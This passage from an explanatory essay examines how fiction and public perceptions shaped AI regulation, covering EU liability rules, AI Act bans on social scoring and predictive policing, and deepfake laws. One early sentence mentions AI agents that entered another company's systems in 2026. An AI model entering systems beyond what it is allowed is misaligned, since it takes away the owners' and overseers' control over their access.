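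The maker can rebut these presumptions, and many countries still allow the defense about scientific knowledge. But it can no longer avoid liability by arguing that a fault in software under its control appeared after the sale. It will most likely owe her the full €60,000. The legislators closed much of the gap in recital AF by changing who has to prove what, without changing the robot's legal status.

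The new directive also covers software without a body. Parliament's 2017 definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which would leave out the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The committee was writing about the robotics industry, which is enough to explain the requirement, though it could also be a case of mis-specification by fiction, since Čapek's and Asimov's robots have bodies.

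### What happened to the proposal

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, less than two weeks after Delvaux's reply, and did not mention electronic persons. It promised guidance on the 1985 directive instead. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed concluded that liability law did not need to give autonomous systems legal personality. On 20 October 2020 a newly elected Parliament also called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, in a second resolution on liability. It asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury.

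That rule could have made the care home pay without proof of negligence if the lifting robot had counted as high-risk, but it never became law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a weaker AI liability directive, which would have kept the fault requirement but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. Critics said it overlapped with the new product directive and the EU AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. A claim against the home therefore still depends on which of the 27 EU countries the resident lives in. Robot personhood played no part in the liability directive's failure, and it is hard to show that the earlier controversy delayed the product directive.

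### American laws against AI personhood

Several US states have barred AI from legal personhood, though no state had granted it. Idaho did so in 2022, in a sentence that also denies personhood to "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. These lists suggest that the legislators were mainly reacting to campaigns for the legal rights of nature, such as the 2019 vote in Toledo, Ohio, to give rights to Lake Erie, and that they added AI to bans aimed at those campaigns.

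A 2025 Ohio bill that deals only with AI would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies, and make people and companies responsible for any harm the systems cause. The marriage clause addresses a situation that appears more often in films than in court records. The company clause has a firmer basis, because the legal scholar Shawn Bayern had argued that existing American law could let software control a limited liability company without any human owner.

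A ban on personhood does not compensate anyone or stop a company from blaming its software. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The maker of the lifting robot could still argue there that the home had misused it or that something else broke the resident's hip, but not that the robot had acted autonomously.

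## Black Mirror, Minority Report and two European bans

Four years after the European Parliament printed Asimov's laws in a footnote, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding general law on AI. Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. Journalists have compared one of these, social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or traits and treating them worse because of the rating), to "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. They usually compare another banned use, software that predicts who will commit a crime, to Steven Spielberg's 2002 film *Minority Report*.

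The Act mentions neither *Black Mirror* nor *Minority Report*, and no speaker named either story in Parliament's debate on 13 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). Many speakers named China. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, said that Europeans did not want mass surveillance, social scoring or predictive policing, adding, "That's what China does, not us."

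If China was the drafters' reference case, it matters how accurate their picture of China was, and whether television had helped to paint it.

### A star rating and a court blacklist

In "Nosedive", people rate each other from one to five stars on their phones after every encounter. Lacie Pound has a rating of 4.2 and needs 4.5 for a discount on a luxury flat. On the way to a wedding that might raise her rating, she annoys a few strangers and drops below the minimum for a seat on a plane. She loses a whole point when she gets angry at the desk, and she ends the episode in a cell. The ratings come from friends, colleagues and baristas, and the government hardly appears.

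China's government published its plan for a "social credit system" in 2014, two years before the *Black Mirror* episode. Foreign reporters often described the plan as a single score for every citizen, and many compared it to the show. Politicians preferred comparisons to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In October 2018 Mike Pence, then the US vice president, called the plan "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

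Researchers who read the Chinese documents found a mix of separate schemes. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs a site that translates Chinese law, wrote in *China Through a Glass, Darkly* (2017) that foreign accounts had confused the government's plans with Sesame Credit, a private score that gave customers perks such as deposit-free rentals. Some cities ran their own schemes, but there was no national score. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started residents at 1,000 points, deducted five for a traffic ticket and added points for good deeds.

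The part of China's social credit system that affected individuals most harshly was a court list of people and companies that had ignored a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. By the end of 2018 the courts had blocked 17.5 million attempts by people on the list to buy plane tickets. Vincent Brussee, then at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, argued in *China's Social Credit System Is Actually Quite Boring* (2021) that most of the rest was agencies sharing records, mainly about companies, and used very little AI.

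An airline can refuse to sell a seat to a Chinese debtor for disobeying a court, and to Lacie Pound in *Black Mirror* for being rude to strangers. There are serious objections to the court's list of debtors, which shames people in public and can affect their families, but it doesn't score people on how likeable they are.

### The word "trustworthiness"

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, would have banned public authorities from using AI to score the "trustworthiness" of people over time. That word is a standard English translation of a central term in China's plan. It describes "Nosedive" poorly, because the rating there measures how much other people like someone. The restriction to public authorities also fits the Chinese system better, since private landlords and airlines act on the ratings in "Nosedive".

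In 2019 the Commission's expert advisory group on AI had also recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. The documents therefore point to a perception of China as the source of the idea. *Black Mirror* may have influenced that perception for some people, but there is no evidence that it did, and the direct comparisons came from the press.

The final text no longer mentions trustworthiness and applies to companies as well as authorities. European Business Review's *AI Act* (2023) reported that members of Parliament had agreed to cover private companies and described social scoring as a "pervasive population control system employed in parts of China". National governments had already accepted this extension in December 2022.

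As adopted, Article 5(1)(c) applies when someone sells or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics", if the resulting score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must either happen in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or be "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

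This ban might not cover Lacie's rating. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, distinguish social scoring from the stars that customers give to drivers and hosts, which only add up human opinions and need not involve AI. The ban would apply if software combined those stars with other information to judge people. The flat and the plane seat would then probably count as unrelated contexts. The discount could also count as worse treatment, since the Commission thinks that rewarding some people can amount to treating the rest worse.

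Europe therefore banned a system that did not exist in the form its politicians described. One example in the guidelines still describes that system, in which a government rates all citizens on their social lives, online activity, shopping and punctuality in paying bills, and people with low scores have trouble travelling, renting and finding work. Another example, a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents who volunteer too little or return library books late, is recognizably a European version of Rongcheng's scheme. But the ban is worded broadly enough to cover much more ordinary systems, which make up most of the Commission's examples.

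### Fraud scores in welfare offices

A national tax authority may not use taxpayers' social habits to select returns for inspection, and a welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. An employment office may not use marital status or addiction to decide who deserves help finding work. The Commission compares this last example to a Polish system for profiling the unemployed, which the authorities abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

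In practice, whether the ban applies depends on which data an office uses. Suppose a city wants to check 500 of its 10,000 housing-benefit claims. If software ranks the claims by declared income, rent and household size, the city is within the law, because those facts determine who is entitled to the benefit. If the software also uses the claimant's internet connection or a husband's birthplace, the ranking becomes social scoring. The ban applies even if nobody loses money, because the Commission treats being singled out for an extra inspection as unfavourable treatment.

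The ban still applies when an official makes the final decision, if the software's score played "a sufficiently important role" in it. When inspectors ask, the office and its supplier have to show that the data were relevant and the treatment proportionate.

The Commission leaves much outside the ban. Banks can score borrowers on income and debts, and an insurer can charge more when a device in the car records speeding. Police can score people on data from many parts of their lives if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is proportionate. The distinction is sometimes hard to follow. A surveillance system in a refugee camp that predicts which migrants will abscond may be banned, but using records of refugees' behaviour in the camp to decide on their resettlement or employment is allowed if the migration rules are respected.

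Critics soon invoked the ban against an ordinary benefits office. In December 2024 two members of the European Parliament, Ohisalo and Søvndal, asked the Commission about Denmark's social security authority, which uses AI to look for benefit fraud. They wrote in *Use of artificial intelligence and social scoring by Danish social security authority* (2024) that the system reportedly relied on social scoring, risked discriminating against certain groups and had enabled mass surveillance. Denmark is an EU member with one of the best-regarded welfare systems in the world, and the question would have been hard to frame if the ban had covered only scoring on the Chinese model.

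### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Commission's most detailed example is a real one, in which a tax authority checks child benefits for fraud, treats low income and dual nationality as warning signs, and labels some parents as guilty of "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Their benefits stop, they must repay what they have received, and they lose the right to an ordinary repayment plan. The Commission cites the Netherlands as a similar case, along with a 2017 report by the Dutch ombudsman on the treatment of 232 families.

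A news story shaped the Dutch policy. In 2013 the broadcaster RTL reported that Bulgarian gangs had claimed Dutch benefits for people who did not live in the country, and members of parliament demanded a crackdown. By then the tax authority was using a model that learned from past claims which new ones to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score, and how the official reviewing the claim was not told why the score was high.

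In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of parents who had used a childcare agency in Eindhoven. As officials and judges then read the law, a parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

In August 2017 the ombudsman called the treatment of the 232 families disproportionate. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax office had processed applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way, and in December a parliamentary committee published its findings under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. By then it had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and it expected there to be about 26,000 of them. The number of recognized victims later passed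 40,000.

Official recognition therefore took three years, counting from the stopped payments to the ombudsman's report, or more than six, counting to the committee's. A lawyer for some of the parents, a handful of reporters and a few persistent members of parliament brought it about without a film to cite. A well-known story might have helped the parents, but it is at least as likely that the story already in circulation, about gangs, did the damage. The gangs were real, so the anchoring did not require fiction. Officials and politicians took an untypical first case and applied it to parents who had made mistakes on a form.

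The software was only part of the problem. Investigators also targeted entire childcare agencies by hand, and the rule on full repayment had nothing to do with AI. A ban on scoring would have removed the nationality indicator but left the repayment rule in place. A separate Dutch system, SyRI, combined data from many government files to find benefit fraud. It ended in February 2020, when a court in The Hague ruled under existing law, without the AI Act, that it violated the right to private life.

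The Dutch government had resigned more than two years before Tudorache said that social scoring was what China did. In the same debate, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, described the danger closer to home. She asked whether computers should use people's neighbourhood, sports club and parents' jobs to decide who will turn out to be a fraudster or a criminal. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, added that a flawed technology is flawed "no matter who uses it".

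### Crimes that have not happened

Vitanov had come closer than anyone else in Parliament to citing fiction. In 2021, he wrote a report on AI in criminal law and said that people had once thought predictive policing possible "only in sci-fi books and movies", according to a press release reprinted in European Business Review. He didn't name a film, and the report led to a resolution with no legal force. He was arguing that predictive policing had become real, much as General Shanahan had asked Congress to believe that military AI was real.

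In *Minority Report*, set in Washington in 2054, three psychics foresee murders. The police arrest the future killers, and the city has not had a murder in six years. Then the psychics foresee the head of the police unit, John Anderton, killing a man he has never met. The plot depends on whether people can change what the psychics have seen, and on a founder of the program who has learned how to hide a murder from it.

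Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime, if the estimate rests "solely" on profiling that person or on judging their personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

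The psychics' method would fall outside this ban even if a computer had replaced them, because they foresee a particular act, with a victim and a time, without knowing anything about the killer's character. The ban is aimed at systems that try to assess a person's character without identifying a particular act. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of traits.

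*Minority Report* and European law share the principle that police should not punish people for what they have yet to do, but the law had it long before the film, as the presumption of innocence. In their 2022 draft report, Tudorache and his co-rapporteur Brando Benifei based the ban on that presumption, on human dignity and on the "particular risk of discrimination", according to *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*. Discrimination plays no part in the film, where the system is fair and almost always right.

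The systems in use were much less accurate. The news site The Markup found that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions one company made for the police of Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 matched a reported crime. *Minority Report* prepares viewers to worry about a machine that predicts the future too well, whereas the people of Plainfield had paid for one that was almost always wrong.

Systems that rate individuals did the harm that the drafters described. Amsterdam kept two automated lists, the Top 600 and the Top 400, the second for children at risk of criminal behaviour. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) interviewed a young man named Sardjoe, whose older brother was put on the Top 400 before he had committed any crime and later became involved in stealing scooters. Sardjoe said the label felt "almost like a self-fulfilling prophecy". One family's account can't show that the list caused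 the thefts, but it does show how a prediction could become impossible to check because the police act on it. The Commission's examples of systems that are likely banned now include one that rates children by the risk scores of their siblings and friends.

The closest match to the film is a Chinese policing system unrelated to social credit. Police in Xinjiang used it to flag people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours, and officials investigated those flagged and sent some to detention camps. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Tudorache's sentence about China was therefore fair on predictive policing but misleading about Europe.

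The film's fame did not hurry officials. Amsterdam started the Top 600 in 2011, nine years after the film came out, and the ban took effect 14 years later. In the October 2021 debate, van Sparrentak asked her colleagues to imagine waking up to find police in the house because AI had flagged them as a suspect. Fair Trials, a group that campaigns for defendants' rights, reproduced the speech. The scene could have come from *Minority Report*, but she did not mention the film. Reporters supplied the film references, and they did not all choose *Minority Report*. PC Gamer's *The EU's incoming AI Act* compared the law to *I, Robot*.

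### Predicting places

Much predictive policing software divides a city into small areas and scores each one to direct police patrols. The European Commission says that this "in principle" involves no assessment of an individual and is outside the ban.

The trouble with such software is a feedback loop. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same population and the same amount of crime. The police have ten patrols, and each makes ten arrests a year wherever it goes. Officers used to spend more time in North, so the records begin with 60 arrests there and 40 in South.

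If the software divides patrols in proportion to past arrests, North gets six and South gets four. They make 60 and 40 arrests, and the totals become 120 and 80. Both districts have the same amount of crime, but each year's arrests will make it seem that North has 50 percent more. More data won't correct the error, because the number of arrests in each district depends on how many patrols are sent there.

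The effect is stronger if the software concentrates patrols where it predicts the most crime. Suppose it sends eight patrols to whichever district has more recorded arrests and two to the other. The totals are 140 in North and 60 in the other district after one year, 220 and 80 after two, and 300 and 100 after three. North's share of recorded arrests has risen from 60 to 75 percent and will approach 80, even though no one there has behaved differently.

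Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this mechanism in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by running a simulation in which a published crime-prediction algorithm was applied to real drug-arrest records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police mostly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, some patrols followed an algorithm and others followed human analysts, and the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly. Some of the researchers who ran that experiment had helped to found the company that sold the software.

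The loop is strongest for offences that officers find only by looking, such as drug possession, and weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, because a household will call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. The same loop affects checks for benefit fraud. An office that inspects more foreign claimants will find more errors among them, and a model trained on those findings will select more foreign claimants for inspection.

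In July 2021, the European Parliament committee responsible for Vitanov's report warned that errors in police algorithms "can be reinforced by feedback loops", according to the Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*. The ban that followed does not address these loops when the software scores only places. If a police force uses a district's score to judge someone who lives there, the Commission treats the system as one that makes predictions about people, and the ban applies if the judgement rests only on the profile. This does not protect a resident of North who is stopped more often because more patrols are on the street.

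### Films or bargaining

The successive drafts do not support the idea that *Minority Report* caused the gap. A critic of fictional precedents could argue that lawmakers banned accusations against individuals and overlooked the patrol map because the film is about police who accuse individuals.

| Text | Social scoring | Crime prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Banned for public authorities | Allowed for police, with safeguards |
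| National governments, December 2022 | Banned for companies too | Allowed for police, with safeguards |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned for companies too | Banned, including predictions that use a person's location or the past crimes of groups, and for administrative offences |
| Final Act, 2024 | Banned for companies too | Banned only if based solely on profiling or personality, and only for criminal offences |

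Parliament first voted for a much broader ban than the final one, and it might have covered some of the software that predicts places. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023) gives the result as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. If the film had set the limits, the narrow version would have come first. The national governments, which run the police, had not wanted to ban crime prediction at all. The word "solely" puts the final ban between the two positions, as one would expect from a bargain.

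Campaigners and party politics had also moved Parliament before that. EDRi's *Celebrating a strong European Parliament stance on AI in law enforcement* credits a push by civil society groups for the resolution of October 2021. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, after the centre-right European People's Party had failed four times to remove provisions on fundamental rights. The votes are on record, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, took part in the push and has a reason to stress its importance.

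The final negotiations were private, so the public record does not show who conceded which word or what lobbyists said. Bargaining explains the scoring ban less well, because there was little to bargain about. No government wanted to defend social scoring, which was widely associated with China, and the ban grew broader as it passed between institutions. The distorted picture made the ban easy to support, which may have helped here. By the time the Commission applied the ban to welfare offices, the governments that run them had already agreed to it.

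That advantage was a drawback in the other debate. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative, complained in June 2023 that opponents brought up China to silence anyone with a legitimate security concern. He was talking about exceptions for facial recognition, but the complaint applies more widely, because a comparison with a dictatorship can win an argument even if nobody explains how a particular system works or what it gets wrong.

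The compromise on crime prediction limits what the ban covers. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the ban's three conditions must all be met and that together they set a high threshold. A police force can get around the word "solely" by adding other evidence, though the Commission insists that the additions be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban does not cover predictions of administrative offences, including tax irregularities. Most of the Dutch parents were never accused of a crime, so only the scoring ban would clearly have protected them.

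### No cases yet

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August that year. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far its own public bodies, including welfare offices and police forces, can be fined. The Commission's guidelines are also non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, so a court could read either ban more narrowly.

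The silence may mean that some offices quietly dropped the indicators the Commission had listed, or that nobody has looked. Outside observers can't easily tell which, because people who receive an inspection letter seldom learn that software selected them.

Crime-prediction software that the ban doesn't cover counts as high-risk, so police forces must supervise it and suppliers must test it and document how it works. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in March 2026 Parliament voted to postpone them, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote was on a package that also added a ban on apps for making fake nude images. The package became law in July, and the duties for police software now begin on 2 December 2027.

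## Deepfakes, from feared election forgeries to sexual images

The EU package that postponed the duties for crime-prediction software also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, nine years after reporters first wrote about such images.

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI makes a real person seem to do or say something they did not. The word began as the user name of an anonymous member of the discussion site Reddit, who opened a forum called "deepfakes" on 2 November 2017. Members used AI software to put famous women's faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. On 11 December, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017) described a video that seemed to show Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*, having sex with her stepbrother.

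By mid-January 2018 forum members had made FakeApp, which let people without technical skills run the software, according to Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February. By then some users were targeting women who were not famous. *Deep Fakes*, a 2018 law article by Chesney and Citron, quotes a user who wanted a pornographic video of an ex-girlfriend. Another had made one of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photographs from her social media accounts.

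So the main harm was visible within weeks, but politicians and reporters focused for much of the next few years on one that had not happened, a forged video that swings an election or starts a war.

### Forged video in films and in law journals

Film-makers had imagined forged video for decades. In *The Running Man* (1987), which opens in 2017, a television network edits footage to blame a policeman for a massacre he refused to commit. It later puts his face on another man's body to fake his death on air. The plot of *Rising Sun* (1993) depends on an altered security recording of a killing, with one man's face replaced by another's. In *Wag the Dog* (1997), a president's advisers hire a Hollywood producer to invent a war shortly before an election.

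*The Capture*, a BBC thriller that began in September 2019, updated the idea. Intelligence officers alter security-camera footage in real time, and a soldier is suspected of a crime he did not commit. In the second series, a man finds his own double at the door of his hotel room. Den of Geek's *The Capture May Feel Like Science-Fiction, But Real-Time Deepfake Tech is Here* used that scene to introduce the real technology.

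*The Running Man* and *Rising Sun* correctly anticipated face swapping. But in both films, and in the first series of *The Capture*, someone frames a man for violence, and the danger is that people will believe the forgery. The face-swapped video of Gadot humiliated her whether or not anyone believed it.

The most famous early deepfake of a politician was a short piece of fiction. In April 2018 BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump, until the video showed the film director Jordan Peele speaking the words. Peele meant it as a warning, as Russell had meant *Slaughterbots*. Peele's video gave audiences a president as their example of a deepfake, four months after the first reports about Gadot.

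Chesney and Citron wrote the list of hypothetical cases that most shaped the debate in Washington. It included an official taking a bribe, soldiers murdering civilians, a false warning of a missile strike on Los Angeles, and an audio clip that incriminates a candidate on the eve of an election. They argued that elections are especially vulnerable because a lie released just before the vote can spread before the victim has time to disprove it.

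Chesney and Citron based their election case on a real operation of 2017, in which Russian hackers stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, altered some and released them. They asked what would have happened if the hackers had used a convincing video and timed it better. A footnote lists episodes of *Homeland*, *Taken* and *The Good Fight*, all from March and April 2018, to show that screenwriters were "already building such prospects into their plotlines". Television writers and law professors were describing the same danger in the same months, and both had the Russian hacking of 2016 to draw on.

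They also discussed the sexual videos, predicting that most victims would be women and describing the psychological damage and lost jobs. But they put this under one of two headings about harm to individuals and organizations, and followed it with nine headings about harm to society.

### An imaginary bribe and a real victim

The House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) is the transcript of a hearing on 13 June 2019. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, said that in 2016 he had feared Russia would mix forged documents with the ones it had stolen. He then asked members to imagine "more nightmarish scenarios", starting with a fake video of a candidate accepting a bribe.

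Members mentioned fiction only in passing. Brad Wenstrup remembered wondering how the makers of *Forrest Gump* had done their effects, and said that people now seemed to be living in *The Truman Show*. Denny Heck twice quoted the inscription over the gate of hell in Dante. The bribe scenario came up much more often. Citron, a witness, used it, and Chris Stewart joked that bribes were "so 1970s" before using it too. Near the end, Schiff imagined a fake recording of Wenstrup discussing a bribe. This expert scenario gave the legislators a shared picture, much as the clip from *WarGames* had in 1983.

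Citron also told them about a real victim, Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who writes about corruption and the persecution of religious minorities. After Ayyub published a provocative article in April 2018, a fake sex video of her spread to millions of phones. People then sent her rape threats and shared her home address. She could not work and stayed offline for several months.

Heck asked whether this would have been a crime in the United States. Citron said that the person who made the video probably would not be prosecuted. Cyberstalking laws require repeated conduct by the same person, and in Ayyub's case one person had posted the picture, another the address and another the claim that she was available for sex. Citron was describing a gap in the law that was already hurting people, but the committee soon returned to the subject of Russia.

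It had reason to, since it oversees the intelligence agencies. Schiff also wanted social media companies to act before the 2020 election. But the political fake that members kept discussing was a doctored video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, made without AI, that had received millions of views in 48 hours.

Newspapers had a similar emphasis. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, read 387 English-language news articles about deepfakes from January 2018 to July 2019. The articles rarely covered actual incidents. Reporters instead imagined detailed worst cases, which Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson considered as much science fiction as history. They suggest that this coverage also served the profession, because a future full of forgeries makes trustworthy journalists more necessary. Gosse and Burkell found that news articles did treat nonconsensual sexual content as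 one of four problems with deepfakes, though they emphasized the four unequally. Reporters also sometimes cited famous fiction when covering the sexual videos. KQED introduced an early report on them with the words "we're basically in 'Black Mirror' now."

### What Deeptrace counted in 2019

Three months after the hearing, the Dutch security company Deeptrace published *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), which counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Of the 14,678 videos, 96 percent were pornographic. On the five pornographic sites the company examined, all the faces used were women's, and a quarter belonged to South Korean pop singers. The four largest sites had received more than 134 million views.

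The company counted 13,254 deepfake videos on specialized pornographic sites and 802 on mainstream pornographic sites, which left about 620 that were not pornographic. Politicians made up 12 percent of the people in the deepfakes on 14 popular YouTube channels. If that share held for all the non-pornographic videos, about 75 would have shown politicians, compared with about 14,000 pornographic deepfakes of women.

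The number of videos doesn't measure the damage they do, and someone worried about elections could argue that a single forgery at the right moment would matter more than thousands of videos on obscure sites. Deeptrace also sold detection services, so it had an interest in raising alarm, though that would have been a reason to exaggerate the political danger too. The count left out videos that people shared privately, so it probably missed many victims who were not famous.

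The survey also describes how the harm was reaching them. DeepNude, an app released on 23 June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on men. The site had 95,464 active users that month. Its makers withdrew the app within days of the first critical article, but copies continued to circulate. A licence cost $50, and the images that paying customers made carried a small mark saying "fake". Many people proposed similar labels as a remedy for political deepfakes, but this one did not help the woman in the picture.

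Henry Ajder of Deeptrace told reporters that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that people were forgetting the women whom deepfakes were already harming (Tech Times, 2019). Cox, writing in Vice, drew the same conclusion from the count. Scharre, who had faulted *Slaughterbots* for assuming too much, predicted in the same survey that it was "only a matter of time" before someone tried to manipulate an election with deepfakes.

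In the survey's most serious political case, people mistook a real video for a deepfake. At the end of 2018 the government of Gabon released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of public view for months after a stroke. He looked strange, and a politician and many others called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong with him. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation.

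Chesney and Citron had warned of a similar problem, in which a liar takes advantage of public awareness of deepfakes to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. They called this advantage the "liar's dividend". In Gabon it was the public that disbelieved a genuine recording, and warnings about deepfakes may have made that easier.

### Which laws came first

If the feared harm had determined the laws, election rules would have come first everywhere. The record is more mixed.

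| Lawmaker | Election forgeries | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No law in 2019 | Crime to share them, July 2019 |
| Texas | Crime within 30 days of an election, September 2019 | Crime, September 2023 |
| California | Ban within 60 days of an election, signed October 2019 | Right to sue, signed the same day; crime, signed September 2024 |
| US Congress | Reports on foreign deepfakes, December 2019 | Crime to publish them and a duty on platforms to remove them, May 2025 |
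| European Union | Duty to label deepfakes of any kind, 2024 | Directive telling members to make sharing a crime, 2024; ban on nudification apps, applied December 2026 |

Virginia acted first, adding fake images to its ban on sharing intimate pictures without consent. California's legislature passed its two deepfake laws together (Tech Brew, 2019). In both states, activists had campaigned against nonconsensual pornography for years, and lawmakers had a statute or a model to extend.

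Texas and Congress are much better examples of policy that may have targeted the wrong harm. The Texas Senate's analysis of its bill described election interference as perhaps the greatest potential threat from deepfakes, and the state took four more years to make sexual deepfakes a crime. Congress's first provisions on deepfakes, in the defense act of December 2019, asked intelligence officials to report on foreign governments' use of them. A federal law that helped people in Ayyub's position came more than five years later.

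The wording of the election laws is weak evidence that either films or law professors influenced them. A limit of 30 or 60 days would suit the danger of a forgery that appears too late for a reply, but the same two numbers are in the federal campaign finance act of 2002, which restricted some broadcast advertisements within 30 days of a primary and 60 days of a general election. A drafter could have chosen them without having heard of deepfakes.

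The EU's AI Act is a clearer example of the wrong frame. The 2024 act treats deepfakes as a problem of deception, so it requires anyone who uses AI to make one to disclose that it is artificial, except people acting privately. A man who posts a fake nude of his former girlfriend therefore does not have to label it under the act, and a label would not have helped her.

### Election laws in court

Jim Himes told the 2019 hearing that one of the scarier things he had heard was Citron's suggestion that platforms should have taken the Pelosi video down. He worried about the threat to a "centuries-long tradition of satirizing people like us". Five years later, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against election deepfakes, partly because it restricted satire.

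In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her seem to call herself a diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said it should be illegal. In September Newsom signed a law that widened the ban on deceptive election media and another that required large platforms to remove it. Kohls sued at once. Within weeks a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law, and in August 2025 he struck down both, ruling that the first violated freedom of speech and that the second conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

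In January 2025 a judge in Minnesota declined to suspend a similar law, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The legal difficulty comes from *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which Citron had explained to the committee. In that case the Supreme Court protected even deliberate lies unless they cause a recognized kind of harm. A false advertisement about a politician is much closer to the speech that courts protect most than sexual images of private people are. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota had already upheld laws against sharing real sexual images without consent.

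Many legislatures have chosen a weaker rule that is easier to defend. The American Prospect (2026) reports that most state laws on election deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the magazine that lawmakers moving at their usual speed would be "addressing yesterday's problems".

### What happened at the elections

Several of the imagined cases eventually happened. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to show a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, Zelensky denied it almost at once, and the army fought on. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The timing was almost exactly what Chesney and Citron had described, because Slovak media were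 observing a pre-election silence. The race had been close and Šimečka's party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording decided the result. In October 2025 a false news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election days before the vote, which she won by a wide margin.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked for a pattern beyond these single cases by examining all 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 had no deceptive intent. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid arrest. Of the 39 deceptive uses, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the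 other 35 were attempts to mislead voters.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a voice actor or a photo editor. Fakes made without AI were also seven times as common as AI fakes in one American collection, and more than twenty times as common in Bangladesh. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false stories spread because partisans want to believe them, so cheaper production changes little.

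The two had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they had a view to defend. *Wired* could record only the fakes that somebody noticed, and cost is a poor measure of effect. Their evidence is still much better than the scenarios they used it to test. It also agrees with PolitiFact's report in December 2024 that AI did not drive the main false stories before the American election, such as the one about immigrants eating pets.

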